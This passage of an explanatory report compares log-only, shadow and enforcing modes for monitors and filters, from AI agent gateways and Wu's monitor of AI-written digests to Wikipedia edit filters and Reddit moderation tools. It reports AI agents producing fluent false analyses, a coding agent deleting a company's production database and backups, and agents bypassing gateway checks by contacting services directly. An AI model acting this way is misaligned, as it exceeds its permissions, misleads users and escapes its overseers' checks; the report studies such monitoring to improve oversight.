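AWS lists a few other limitations. Changes take some seconds to reach the engine. The lists of matches and flips stop at 1,000 entries per request, although the metrics give complete totals. Evaluation of log-only policies can also be incomplete, so some matches or flips may be missing. A separate metric counts these gaps, and an operator should check it before relying on a flip count of zero.

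### A monitor for plausible mistakes

AWS's documentation explains how a trial works but includes no results from one. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) reports results from a production system whose AI agents write digests and analyses. The system sometimes turned an internal error into fluent, false text. In one incident, it turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened. In an earlier study of the system, Wu found that people reading its output had discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests passed.

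Wu built a monitor that reads the output every morning. Five fixed rules check for signs of past incidents, such as error codes inside a digest or the same filler text three or more times. When a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must support its verdict with an exact quote from it. The monitor discards any verdict without one.

In shadow mode, verdicts appeared only in a separate part of a daily report. After promotion, they would also lower the output's quality score and alert a person. Wu calls the promoted mode "enforcing", but the monitor never blocks or corrects anything, so it is closer to notify-only mode.

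Wu had built the monitor and also had to decide whether it was ready, and therefore borrowed a safeguard from experimental science, preregistration, which means fixing the rules of a study before looking at its data. The criteria for promotion were:

- no unrepaired pattern of false alarms that recurred daily or across several sources;
- at least one confirmed true alert, or a period without any alerts;
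- almost no language-model calls on days without alerts.

A second document set out how to analyse the period after promotion. It defined which days counted and how to judge an alert, and it committed Wu to reporting a quiet period as an absence of evidence. Wu dates it July 31, before the analysis but five days after the monitor's first run following promotion, when the period had already begun.

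### The shadow run

The monitor raised a false alarm on June 29, during its first production run. The rule against repeated filler fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources share. The repetition was part of their format, so the alarm would have come back every day. Wu changed the rule that day so that it applied only to repeated descriptive text, added a test for the error and checked that the monitor still caught the old incidents. The registered 26-day shadow period ran from June 30 through July 25, and the monitor issued no verdicts during it.

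On July 24, Wu checked the criteria and decided to promote the monitor. The preparations revealed two more faults. The program that launched the monitor never loaded the monitor's mode setting, so the switch would have had no effect. The monitor's own tests had also been adding fake failures to the production record for about two months. Wu fixed both, but a third fault remained until the day after the switch. According to the reports, verdicts affected the quality scores, but the software added the verdicts too late to change the scores.

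Wu also tested the five fixed rules offline.

| Test cases | Flagged | What the result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 faulty outputs from past incidents | 6 | Wu wrote the rules from these incidents |
| 4 sound outputs | 0 | The true false-positive rate could still be 53% |
| 4 faulty outputs of kinds that no rule covered | 0 | Recall on new kinds of fault is probably low |

For each of the six past incidents, Wu switched off the rule that caught it, and the monitor then missed the faulty output. This confirms that each detection depends on a working rule. But the monitor can only find faults in text it reads. Of 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, 16 left no trace in such text and five left only a partial one.

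After promotion, the monitor ran for 12 usable days, again without a verdict. Wu excluded the first day under the registered rules and lost another because the computer was off. Wu reports precision as undefined because there were no alerts to count. By October 5, the record contained 56 more entries and still no verdict.

### What 26 quiet days prove

A run of quiet days only sets an upper limit on the chance of an alert, just as a run of correct proposals from Azure SRE Agent only sets an upper limit on the chance of a wrong one. If the chance of an alert is the same every day and the days are independent, then after 26 days without one, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or about 11% (the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 13%). Those 26 days are therefore compatible with alerts on about 40 days a year. Adding the 68 quiet entries after promotion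 would reduce the limit to about 3%, but Wu added a sixth rule in August, so those entries don't all describe the same monitor.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The star-rating alarm would have fired every day until someone fixed it, and a source that changes its format could start a similar series even after a quiet month.

Silence reveals even less about recall. Let *v* be the chance that a day contains one violation and *r* the monitor's recall. If there are no false alarms, the chance of 26 quiet days is

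(1 − *v* × *r*)^26.

The 26 days of silence limit only the product of the system's daily mistake rate and the share of mistakes the monitor catches, to about 11%. If the system made a mistake every other day and the monitor caught one in five, the monitor would still have a 6% chance of staying silent for all 26 days. A monitor that caught nothing would stay silent however many mistakes the system made.

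There is evidence that Wu's monitor missed faults. On August 18, while the monitor was silent, its operator noticed that a nightly digest contained an invented credibility label and rated a social-media source too highly. None of the five rules could detect either error, so Wu wrote a sixth to detect them. In late September, an audit found that the monitor had been reading only the last section from any source that ran more than once a day. This fault had been present since the monitor was created, so it affected all 26 days of the shadow period.

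Wu's promotion criteria don't guard against this, because a monitor that had stopped working would meet all of them. It would raise no false alarms, its quiet period would satisfy the second criterion, and it would cost nothing to run. Wu accepted the risk because changing one setting would reverse the promotion, and because useful monitors had previously never left shadow mode. That is reasonable when a mistaken verdict only produces an unnecessary alert. For a rule that freezes accounts, an operator should also require some true detections.

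One way to estimate the monitor's recall is to plant known faults in the live stream and count how many it flags. If it caught all 20 planted faults, recall on faults of that kind would be at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Wu's offline cases tested the rules in a similar way but could not show that the monitor was skipping part of its production input. Planting copies of old incidents in the live stream could have shown that. Estimating recall on new kinds of fault requires examples that the rules' author hasn't seen.

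The study covers one system, and nobody outside the project labelled the cases. Wu discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the monitor and drafted the paper. But the code and records are public, and Wu reports 11 failures of the monitor itself, so the study doesn't seem promotional.

### Staged rollouts and the reviewers' workload

Other designs add intermediate steps between shadow mode and full enforcement. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a program that checks agents' proposed actions and can allow them, refuse them or send them to a person for review. Refusal takes precedence over review, and review over permission. An action that matches no rule goes to review, whereas AgentCore would refuse it. They recommend four stages:

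1. Observe: log the agents' actions without judging them.
2. Shadow: compute decisions and have reviewers examine any that differ from existing practice.
3. Selective enforcement: apply narrow rules to well-understood actions and leave ambiguous ones to people.
4. Broad enforcement: extend the rules once the team understands their effects, the review load and how to handle incidents.

Before changing a rule, the team can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases and list those that the new version would newly allow, refuse or send to review.

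Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams may bypass a policy or approve everything mechanically if it sends too many harmless actions to people. In their own test of VeriWeave, two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. They agreed on every case, allowing 80, sending 20 to review and refusing 50. VeriWeave allowed none of the 70 cases they would have reviewed or refused, but it sent 30 of the 80 harmless cases to review. Harmless cases would thus make up 60% of its 50-case review queue.

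A shadow stage can measure this queue before anyone has to work through it, but not how carefully people would review the cases once they had hundreds a day. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the share of unnecessary reviews, the waiting time and each reviewer's load after enforcement begins. The four stages are a recommendation, and their tests used constructed cases, so it is not yet known how well the sequence works in a company.

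PayPal uses staged rollout in its daily operations. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that connects the company's staff and applications to AI models. The gateway runs on Envoy, an open-source program for directing network traffic, and serves more than 12,000 developers. Its policies control who can use which model and how much each person can spend. Trial programs for new models and budgets have three enforcement settings: off, shadow and authoritative.

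Shadow mode matters for budgets because a new spending cap also counts what people have already spent in the current period. If an administrator introduced a monthly cap of $100 on the 20th and enforced it at once, everyone who had already spent $100 that month would lose access. In shadow mode, users and administrators can see how close each person is to the cap without anyone losing access. Once enforcement begins, a typical rule sends a warning email at 90% of the allowance and blocks access at 100%.

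These caps don't require someone to review each request, but they could flood people with messages. PayPal's gateway sends one email when someone crosses a threshold instead of one per request, and it combines notices to managers into a digest. Sasidharan and colleagues report the system's speed, scale and reliability, but not how many faulty policies the shadow stage caught.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes another staged process, in which a new version of an agent's security rules first runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic and is then enforced on a limited scale. A person reviews each version before it goes live. Sampling leaves fewer requests to check but can miss rare events. If the sample were 5% of requests and ten attacks occurred during the trial, the sample would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

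### Harm that is over before anyone reads the log

The main objection to log-only rules is that some harm is too fast or too permanent for a log to help. On April 24, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. It took a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A log-only rule against deleting databases would have recorded the call correctly but not stopped it. Notify-only mode would have helped only if the agent had lacked the permission to delete.

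The best response is to enforce narrow, well-understood rules from the start and keep uncertain ones in log-only mode. AgentCore lets an operator enforce a ban on deleting databases while a violence filter only logs.

Such a ban can be worth enforcing even if most of its refusals are mistaken. Suppose a mistaken refusal costs an engineer ten minutes, and a wrongful deletion costs 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, ignoring the lost data. If *p* is the share of attempted deletions that are wrongful, refusing all of them pays off when

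1,800 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*),

which is true once *p* exceeds 1 in 181. The operator doesn't need weeks of shadow data to establish that. For a filter that stops rude messages, by contrast, the two kinds of mistake may cost about the same, so at least half of its refusals would have to be right.

A narrow rule, like a withheld permission, stops only what its author foresaw, and it works only on calls that pass through the gateway. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an agent able to run code may write a program that contacts a service directly and avoids the check. A company that uses somebody else's agent may be unable to intercept its actions and may receive only logs. The company can then protect itself only by limiting what the agent's credentials can do and keeping backups out of the agent's reach.

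Some irreversible actions are also hard to describe in a narrow rule. For example, whether an email to a customer reveals a secret depends on its content, and banning all outside email would stop the agent from doing its job. VeriWeave's review queue can hold such an email until a person reads it, which delays the email and takes some of the reviewer's time.

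## Wikipedia's edit filters and anti-vandalism bots

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have run rules in log-only mode since 2009. Almost anyone can edit an article, and some people insert insults, delete text or post advertising. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so another editor can usually undo the damage in a few clicks. Volunteers therefore have time to test a rule before enforcing it, which they wouldn't have if the harm were a deleted database.

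Edit filters check an edit before Wikipedia saves it and can refuse it, while anti-vandalism bots check edits after they are saved and can undo them. An administrator, a volunteer to whom other editors have given extra rights, normally decides whether to block the person who made the edit.

### Filter 50, line by line

An edit filter is a short piece of code that lists conditions. When someone tries to save an edit, the software tests it against every active filter. Vaseva and Müller-Birn (2020), in *You Shall Not Publish*, reproduce the code of filter 50, "Shouting", which looks for new editors who write in capitals. An edit matches if it meets all of these conditions:

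1. The editor's account is not yet "confirmed". Most accounts gain that status after four days and ten edits.
2. The page is an article, as opposed to a discussion page or a user's own page.
3. The added text has more than 12 characters, not counting spaces.
4. The added text consists only of capitals, digits, spaces and punctuation, with at least five capitals in a row.
5. The removed text does not fit that description. Someone who corrects a line that was already in capitals therefore doesn't trip the filter.
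6. The added text contains none of several exceptions, such as a redirect to another article or a list item that begins with an asterisk.

The edit filter software stops checking a filter's conditions at the first one that fails. In *Edit Filters*, working notes from 2018, Vaseva quotes Wikipedia's advice to begin with the condition that rules out the most edits, usually one about the editor's account.

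In Vaseva and Müller-Birn's example, a new user adds 57SJ7JHWYBJ3QAAGSXCQ to the top of the article on sea otters. The string has 20 characters and ends in eight capitals, so the filter matches it and warns the user.

The filter would also match and log a newcomer's edit that added the line "UNESCO, UNICEF, NATO". It would neither match nor log a vandal's insult that was in capitals but ended with "lol", because a single lower-case letter breaks the fourth condition.

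### What happens after a match

Four actions account for nearly everything that filters do on the English Wikipedia.

| Action | What the author notices | What happens to the edit | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Usually nothing | It goes live | Silent mode |
| Tag | Usually nothing | It goes live with a label in the page history | Notify-only mode |
| Warn | A message before saving | It goes live if the author submits it again | None, because the author decides |
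| Disallow | An error message | It never goes live | Enforcing mode |

Filter managers cannot switch logging off. *You shall not publish* (Vaseva, 2019), the master's thesis behind the later paper, reports that each log entry includes the edit's author, time, page and changes. These fields cover part of an intended-action record. But a log-only filter has no action set, so its entries don't show whether its creator eventually wants to warn people or refuse their edits. Vaseva also doesn't mention a field for a person's verdict.

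Tagging is the filter action closest to notify-only mode. Patrollers, the volunteers who look through recent changes, can find tagged edits and undo the bad ones by hand. But a tag isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so a tagged edit may stay up because a patroller approved it or because no patroller looked.

A warning goes to the person making the edit instead of a reviewer. If a newcomer deletes the whole text of an article, the warning links to the procedure for requesting a deletion and suggests a practice page for test edits. The newcomer can then cancel, revise the edit or save it anyway. This helps with honest mistakes, but a vandal can press save again.

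### From logging to refusing edits

Anyone can propose a filter, but only edit filter managers can create one. Vaseva counted 154 of them in May 2019, all but 11 of whom were administrators. Wikipedia's instructions ask a manager to introduce a filter as follows:

1. Test the code with the debugging and batch-testing tools.
2. Switch the filter on with no action, so that it only logs.
3. Announce it on the edit filter noticeboard, a public discussion page, so that other managers can comment.
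4. Add a tag, a warning or a refusal.

Under the guideline that Vaseva quotes in *Edit Filters*, managers should wait until "a good number of edits have been logged and checked", and a filter that produces "more than a very small percentage of false positives" should usually not refuse edits. Neither phrase gives a number, and a small percentage can still mean many mistakes. Filter 384, which refuses edits that add bad words, had matched about 1.16 million times by early 2019. If 1% of those matches were wrong, that would be about 11,600 mistakes.

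Wu, who built a monitor for AI-written digests, set fixed criteria before the trial but judged the results alone. Wikipedia leaves the threshold to a manager's judgment and invites others to dispute it. Public discussion probably catches errors that a filter's author would overlook, as long as somebody else reads the log. But the instructions require only an announcement, and a manager may skip the logging stage in "urgent situations", which the guideline doesn't define. A manager who skips it must watch the log closely afterwards.

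Refusing edits also requires more than a low error rate. The guideline allows it only for edits that "substantially all good-faith editors would agree are undesirable" and for specific cases on which editors have reached consensus. An edit that breaks a style rule would not qualify, even if the filter identified such edits perfectly.

Promotion from log-only mode is often temporary on Wikipedia. During a wave of vandalism, managers may set a filter to warn editors or refuse their edits, then remove that action once the filter rarely matches. Matches could drop because the vandals gave up or because they found wording the filter misses. Returning the filter to log-only mode lets managers see whether the old pattern comes back, but the log would also miss reworded vandalism.

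### 954 filters and one busy month

Vaseva and Müller-Birn downloaded the filter database on January 6, 2019. It contained 954 filters, including those that managers had deleted, because deleting a filter only marks it as deleted and keeps its record.

| State | Public | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | 110 | 91 | 201 |
| Disabled | 35 | 118 | 153 |
| Deleted | 216 | 384 | 600 |
| Total | 361 | 593 | 954 |

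Their chart of actions implies that about 40 of the 201 enabled filters, roughly one in five, only logged matching edits. Most public filters added a tag, sometimes with a warning. Among hidden filters, whose code ordinary editors cannot see, the most common action was to refuse the edit.

Some of the 40 filters may have been on trial, but others had a lasting use in log-only mode. Filter 650 records new articles that have no categories, the labels that group articles by subject. By early 2019 it had matched nearly 700,000 times and still took no action. A missing category is no reason to refuse an article, but a list of such articles is useful to editors who want to tidy them up.

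Hidden filter 527 looks for bursts of new accounts that might be "sleepers", which someone creates and leaves idle for later misuse. It has a rate limit but triggers no other action, so it only logs matches. In January 2016, matches across all filters reached an unusual peak of 372,907. About 71,900 of these were attempts to create accounts, most of them logged by filter 527.

When Wikipedia's edit filter system was being planned, one prediction was that filters would match less than once every few hours. In January 2016 they matched more than eight times a minute. Reading the log entry for every match, at 30 seconds each, would have taken about 100 hours a day.

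Vaseva found that the surge in new accounts explained part of the peak, but found no satisfactory cause for the rest or for the higher level of matches that followed. Total edits and reverts (edits that undo earlier ones) didn't rise in the same way, and the software's records showed no bug that would account for the peak. Although the filters had recorded this possible attack in detail, the archives of the noticeboard and the filters' discussion page contained no mention of it. Managers may have discussed it on their private mailing list, where they talk about hidden filters.

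MusikBot, a volunteer's program, copies all filter matches to a chat channel, where editors can subscribe to particular filters. For a subscriber, a log-only filter then works as a notify-only one. MusikBot also reports enabled filters that have matched nothing for 30 days. In December 2018, Vaseva noted 11 of these among 203 enabled filters. As with Wu's monitor, someone still has to check whether these filters work.

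### Why filters don't block people

The filter software was built to do more than refuse edits. *Abuse Filter is enabled* (Aude, 2009), a launch report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, listed blocking users among the software's possible actions. The software can block an account indefinitely, strip a user of special rights, or block a range of 65,536 internet addresses for a week. In the logs that Vaseva and Müller-Birn examined, no filter on the English Wikipedia had ever done any of these things.

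Editors had argued about automatic blocking in 2008, before the edit filter launched. Supporters wanted to stop persistent vandals immediately, including those who moved many articles to nonsensical titles. Bots reacted too slowly to some of this vandalism, and people needed several steps to clean it up. Opponents expected filters to block many legitimate editors because they couldn't account for the context of edits. If filter 50 had blocked users automatically, for example, it would have blocked the newcomer who typed "UNESCO, UNICEF, NATO" instead of showing a warning.

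The opponents' argument is strong because a wrong block does much more harm than a wrongly refused edit. If a filter wrongly refuses an edit, its author can change the text and try again. A wrongly blocked author cannot make later edits either, and a range block affects people who made no edit at all. Refusing the edit already keeps the vandalism out of the article, so blocking adds protection only against what the same person does next. An administrator who has seen several edits can usually judge that risk better than a filter that checks only one.

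The English Wikipedia has since disabled automatic blocking, according to a proposed rewrite of the guideline that an editor posted on its edit filter talk page in April 2024. Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, also has global filters that run on many of its sites. The managers of these filters used to avoid blocking by convention. According to *Global AbuseFilter*, when a global filter is set to block on a site where blocking is disabled, the software now logs the match but skips the block. As with GitHub's AI agents, the restriction no longer depends on everyone following an instruction.

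### From a bot's report to an administrator

DatBot is a program that reads the filters' log and reports users who trip certain filters, which are listed on a public page. If a new account tries several times to insert the same insult and one of those filters stops each attempt, DatBot adds the account to a page called "Administrator intervention against vandalism". It can report offensive usernames on a separate page. An administrator can then open the attempted edits, look at the account's other activity and decide whether to block it.

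The log is essential because a refused edit never appears in the article's history. The editor who proposed the rewrite in 2024 had often investigated suspicious contributors but had only just learned that the log shows refused edits. While looking through it, the editor found evidence that had been available to anyone who knew to check there. It pointed to an obvious sock puppet, a second account that someone uses to deceive others or evade a ban.

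DatBot's reports are a clear example of notify-only mode. The share of reports that lead to a block would roughly measure how well the monitored filters work, but Vaseva doesn't give that figure.

Reports can also build on one another. *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Ribes, 2010) follows one vandal from article to article until an administrator imposes a ban. As Vaseva summarises the case, a bot called ClueBot and several volunteers dealt with the vandal's edits along the way. The volunteers used Huggle, which lists suspicious edits and helps people undo them and warn their authors, and Twinkle, which adds browser shortcuts for similar tasks. Geiger and Ribes called this arrangement "distributed cognition" because no single participant identified the vandal alone.

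The administrator was responsible for the ban but probably relied on the earlier decisions. Those decisions can strengthen a case if several people independently judged the edits to be vandalism, but they can also make a weak case look strong. If a bot wrongly undoes two edits and a volunteer trusts the bot about a third, the author will appear to be a repeat offender. An administrator can guard against this by reading the edits instead of counting the warnings.

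### A bot that acts first

ClueBot NG, the machine-learning successor to ClueBot, automatically reverts suspected vandalism, usually within seconds. It works in enforcing mode, but its reverts are easy to undo. Wikipedia also uses ORES, a notify-only system that scores edits and highlights those likely to be damaging so that patrollers can examine them.

Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied what happens to Wikipedia's quality control when bots stop working. According to Vaseva and Müller-Birn's summary, editors eventually undo most malicious edits even when some of the usual tools are down, but they take longer. The main drawback of leaving reverts to people would therefore be that vandalism stays up longer. This may hardly matter for an obscure article, but Vaseva points out that even a brief false claim on a page about someone in the news can reach the media.

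When ClueBot NG undoes an edit, readers no longer see it, but the page history keeps the text and another editor can restore it. Filter 323 tags edits that undo the bot's work. A tagged edit may come from a vandal trying again or from someone correcting the bot's mistake, so patrollers can use the tags to find disputed reverts worth examining. Mistakes they confirm could help ClueBot NG's operators, but the tags cover only reverts that somebody contested.

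Newcomers may leave instead of contesting a revert. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) linked the growing use of bots and tools such as Huggle to a fall in the share of new editors who stayed. Huggle leaves the final decision to a person, so human review evidently didn't remove the problem. The tools made it quick to reject an edit, but helping a newcomer improve one still took time. Some editors also worried that leader boards in a similar tool, STiki, encouraged people to collect easy reverts and avoid edits that needed careful judgment.

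### Public logs and hidden filters

Anyone can read a public filter's code, see which edits it matched and look up who last changed it. An editor who suspects that filter 50 treats newcomers unfairly can check its matches without asking the filter managers for permission.

People whose edits trigger a warning or a refusal also get a link to a page for reporting false positives. Managers and other volunteers check the reports, and managers use the valid ones to correct the filter. Managers learn of some errors this way, but as with appeals on social media, many people never complain. About 70% of the 23.5 million filter matches up to March 2019 came from people who were not logged in, who are probably less likely than experienced editors to find the page or return for an answer.

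Authors seldom notice that a filter has logged or tagged their edits, so they have little reason to report its mistakes until it begins to interrupt their editing. The decision to start refusing edits therefore depends mainly on how carefully filter managers read the log.

Hidden filters remove much of this openness. The public can see a short description of each one, but only administrators, filter managers and a small group of helpers can read the code. If a hidden filter rejects someone's edit, they can report a mistake but cannot point to the faulty condition, and outsiders cannot check whether the rule is too broad. This is a serious loss because hidden filters reject edits more often than they take any other action.

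Some secrecy is justified because vandals can read a public filter's code to learn how to evade it. Filter 50's code, for example, reveals that one lower-case letter defeats it, and a persistent vandal would look for a similar weakness in a stricter filter. Andrew Garrett, who developed the software, originally planned to hide all filters for this reason. Other editors objected that secret rules contradicted Wikipedia's values and would prevent people from noticing errors or abuse. They agreed to hide filters only where necessary, such as against a long-term vandal who would study the code. Managers have still sometimes hidden filters against ordinary vandalism, though they usually make these public later.

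Hidden code also limits what outside researchers can establish. Vaseva and Müller-Birn classified 713 of the 954 filters as targeting vandalism, but they assumed that all 593 hidden filters did so. When a public filter's purpose was unclear, they classified it by its action, counting filters that refused edits as targeting vandalism and those that warned or tagged as targeting honest mistakes. The classification therefore cannot show whether managers reserve refusals for vandals, because it rests partly on the assumption that they do. To measure wrongful refusals, someone would have to judge a sample of the refused edits without knowing which action the filter took.

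Findings from the English Wikipedia also don't generalize well to other language editions. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) describes wide differences in bots and filters between languages. The German edition had 81 enabled filters, 43 of them hidden, when Vaseva and Müller-Birn looked. Every administrator there could change the filters, so more people were able to correct bad ones but also to create them.

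Wikipedia could make hidden filters more accountable without publishing their code. For each one, managers could report how many matches they had checked in the past month and how many of those were mistakes. Vandals would learn little from those two numbers, while other editors could see whether anyone was still reading the log.

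## Reddit: showing moderators what a bot would remove

Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write and enforce their own rules. Many of them use AutoModerator, a program that the moderator Chad Birch wrote in 2013 and Reddit built into the site in 2015. AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of all removals by moderators, according to Reddit figures cited in *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Wikipedia's volunteers can test a new filter in log-only mode, but Reddit moderators have often had to switch a rule on to find out what it does.

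### Report, filter or remove

An AutoModerator rule consists of checks and actions. A check might look for certain words in the title or for a very new account, and a post must meet all of a rule's checks to match. The moderator chooses which action applies to a match. If the gardening forum were a subreddit and a rule matched the reply linking to pruning shears, the three main actions would work as follows.

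| Action | What readers see | What the moderator finds | If no moderator looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The reply | An entry in the moderation queue | The reply stays up |
| Filter | Nothing | An entry in the queue, to approve or remove | The reply stays hidden |
| Remove | Nothing | A line in the log | The reply stays hidden |

Reporting is a notify-only mode. Filtering is a form of enforcement, because AutoModerator hides the reply before anyone has judged it, but it also puts the reply in a queue for a moderator to review. Nobody has to review a removal. One moderator told Song and colleagues that he wouldn't see removed posts "unless I go searching in the automoderator log", which he didn't do often.

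A moderator who wants to see a rule's false positives should start with reporting or filtering. Both take more time from volunteers, who already give a lot of it. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites an estimate that volunteer moderation on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year.

### Why moderators trust or doubt AutoModerator

Shagun Jhaver, a doctoral student who moderated several subreddits himself, and three colleagues interviewed 16 moderators of popular subreddits about AutoModerator. They found that people still have to clean up after the program, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a research review, reports that moderators like AutoModerator because they can read its rules and adapt them to their community. But they have to keep updating the rules as users change their language, and they exchange many messages with people it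 wrongly banned.

Readable rules help only if a moderator can trace a mistake to the line that caused it. Song and colleagues interviewed five moderators, and two had trouble doing this. One had seen AutoModerator pick out comments in which he couldn't find the offending word. Moderators can give each rule a reason that appears in the log, but the log doesn't highlight the word that matched.

Jhaver and colleagues also found that only a few moderators write AutoModerator rules, because the skill is hard to learn, as Song and colleagues report. The other moderators have to trust rules they didn't write.

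Testing was improvised too. Two of the five interviewees used spare accounts to publish made-up posts and see whether AutoModerator caught them. This can confirm that a rule catches the post that whoever wrote it had in mind, but it shows little about what else the rule will catch.

### Trying a draft rule on old posts

Song and colleagues built ModSandbox to show moderators a rule's effects before it goes live. A moderator imports old posts from the subreddit and writes a draft rule, and ModSandbox colours the posts that the rule matches. It also looks for likely mistakes:

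1. The moderator collects a few examples of posts that the rule should catch.
2. A language model turns every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. ModSandbox averages the lists for the examples and measures how close each of the other posts is to that average.
4. Posts that match the rule but differ most from the examples go to the top of a list of possible false alarms. Posts that resemble the examples but don't match go to the top of a list of possible misses.

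If a rule against advertising looked for the word "sale", a post about a village plant sale should rank high among the possible false alarms, and an advertisement without the word should rank high among the possible misses.

Song and colleagues tested ModSandbox with 20 moderators and 595 posts from one week on r/cscareerquestions, a subreddit about computing careers. Each moderator wrote rules to find posts asking how to get a computing job without a relevant degree, and separate rules to find posts about COVID-19. In both tasks, AutoModerator would have replied with useful information, so a false positive would have been only a minor nuisance.

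All 20 participants first wrote the best rules they could in a basic system that let them browse, sort and search the posts. Ten then revised their rules in ModSandbox, while the other ten, the control group, tried again in the basic system.

| Measure | ModSandbox group, first and second try | Control group, first and second try |
|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases per moderator, degree task | 10.6 → 16.8 | 8.5 → 9.6 |
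| Agreement between moderators' rules, degree task | 0.037 → 0.156 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Agreement between moderators' rules, COVID-19 task | 0.614 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.676 |

The agreement score, Fleiss' kappa, is 0 when the rules agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they all match the same posts.

ModSandbox was most clearly useful against gross errors. One moderator's first rule for the degree task matched 552 of the 595 posts and would have removed them all if it had been a live removal rule. After using ModSandbox, he narrowed it to 108 matches. Five others whose rules matched more than 50 posts also narrowed them, and the four whose rules matched fewer broadened them. In the control group, six moderators changed nothing in either task, and one expanded a rule from 36 matches to 467.

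It is less clear that the revised rules were accurate. Two students labelled the posts that each rule should have caught, but they disagreed so often that Song and colleagues didn't score the moderators' rules against the labels. For example, one student counted posts about whether a coding "bootcamp" was useful as part of the degree task, and the other did not. The students marked only a few dozen posts per task, though, so two revised rules that still matched 205 and 275 posts must have been wrong about most of them.

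Song and colleagues instead measured how closely the matched posts resembled three examples. They used the same algorithm that ranks ModSandbox's suggestions, so moderators who followed the suggestions would tend to score better even if the algorithm was mistaken. The improvement on the degree task still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and there was no significant change on the COVID-19 task.

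Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since moderators can make the same mistake, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. On the COVID-19 task, the control group's first rules agreed with each other more closely than the other group's rules did after using ModSandbox.

The suggestions also worked less well on that task. People mentioned the pandemic in posts about many different subjects, and the language model was trained on text written before the pandemic. One participant worried that concentrating on the suggestions would make him miss important posts. This is a form of automation bias, which could arise with any tool that puts cases in order for people to review.

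### Crossmod and the removals of other communities

ModSandbox needs a person to write the rule. A classifier can instead learn from what moderators removed in the past, but a small subreddit may have too few removals to learn from. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) used 2.8 million removals from 100 subreddits to train a separate classifier for each subreddit, which can predict whether that subreddit's moderators would remove a new comment.

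If 95 of the 100 classifiers predict removal, the comment probably breaks a norm that most of Reddit shares, such as a ban on slurs. If only five do, it may break a local rule. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used 85 of 100 subreddits as the threshold for a shared norm. A moderation bot could base its response on this count, for instance by reporting a comment when 70 classifiers predict removal and removing it when 95 do.

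Chandrasekharan then led the development of Crossmod, a moderation system that combines classifiers in this way. The researchers first interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the limits of their existing tools (*Crossmod*, 2019). They then ran the system in a simulation of real-time conversations from two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers each. Crossmod scored real comments but couldn't affect the original threads, and four moderators reviewed a selection of the comments.

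Crossmod had an accuracy of 86% and a recall of over 87.5% when measured against the moderators' judgments. The moderators would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. Yet 98.3% of the flagged comments were still online when the researchers wrote their paper.

If the researchers had measured Crossmod's precision against the subreddits' own removals, it would have been under 2% instead of about 95%. The subreddits' moderators may never have seen most of the comments Crossmod flagged, or may have read them in context and decided to leave them up. The four reviewers may also have been stricter than moderators usually are. If the researchers collected the comments after moderators had cleaned up the threads, the sample would have contained few removed comments.

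The 95.3% may not hold for ordinary traffic either. If all three figures describe the same set of comments, at least 83% of that set must have deserved removal. Crossmod would then have flagged at least 21% of the acceptable comments. In a subreddit where one comment in 20 breaks the rules, its precision would be at most 18%.

### Past removals as an answer key

Many studies of moderation tools count an error whenever the tool's verdict differs from what moderators did. This takes little work because the decisions already exist, but it measures only how well the tool conforms to them. Suppose the gardening forum's moderators had spent years removing every post about growing cannabis, although no rule forbade the subject. Such a study would count errors against a classifier that followed the written rules, but none against one that removed all those posts.

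Moderators also disagree with each other. *Venire* (2024) cites audits that found disagreement rates as high as 16% and 23%. Suppose these are the rates at which two moderators disagree about the same post, and each moderator independently departs from the team's shared view in a share *e* of cases. The rate of disagreement is then

2*e*(1 − *e*),

which makes *e* about 9% for the lower figure and 13% for the higher one. A bot that matched the team's shared view every time would agree with individual past decisions in only 87% to 91% of cases. A bot that scored much higher would probably have learned the moderators' individual mistakes as well.

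Comments that stayed up are an even less reliable guide, because moderators may never have reviewed them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) uses classifiers trained on past removals to estimate how many violations moderators left up. This method can find comments that resemble removed ones, but it will tend to miss abuse that moderators have always tolerated.

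A better answer key would come from several moderators who judge the same comments without seeing the bot's verdict or each other's. Doing that for every comment would take too much time. *Venire* therefore proposes a system that uses machine learning to find the cases on which moderators are likely to disagree and sends only those to a panel. A team testing a bot could have such a panel judge those cases, plus a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that the moderators share.

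### Language models that read the rules

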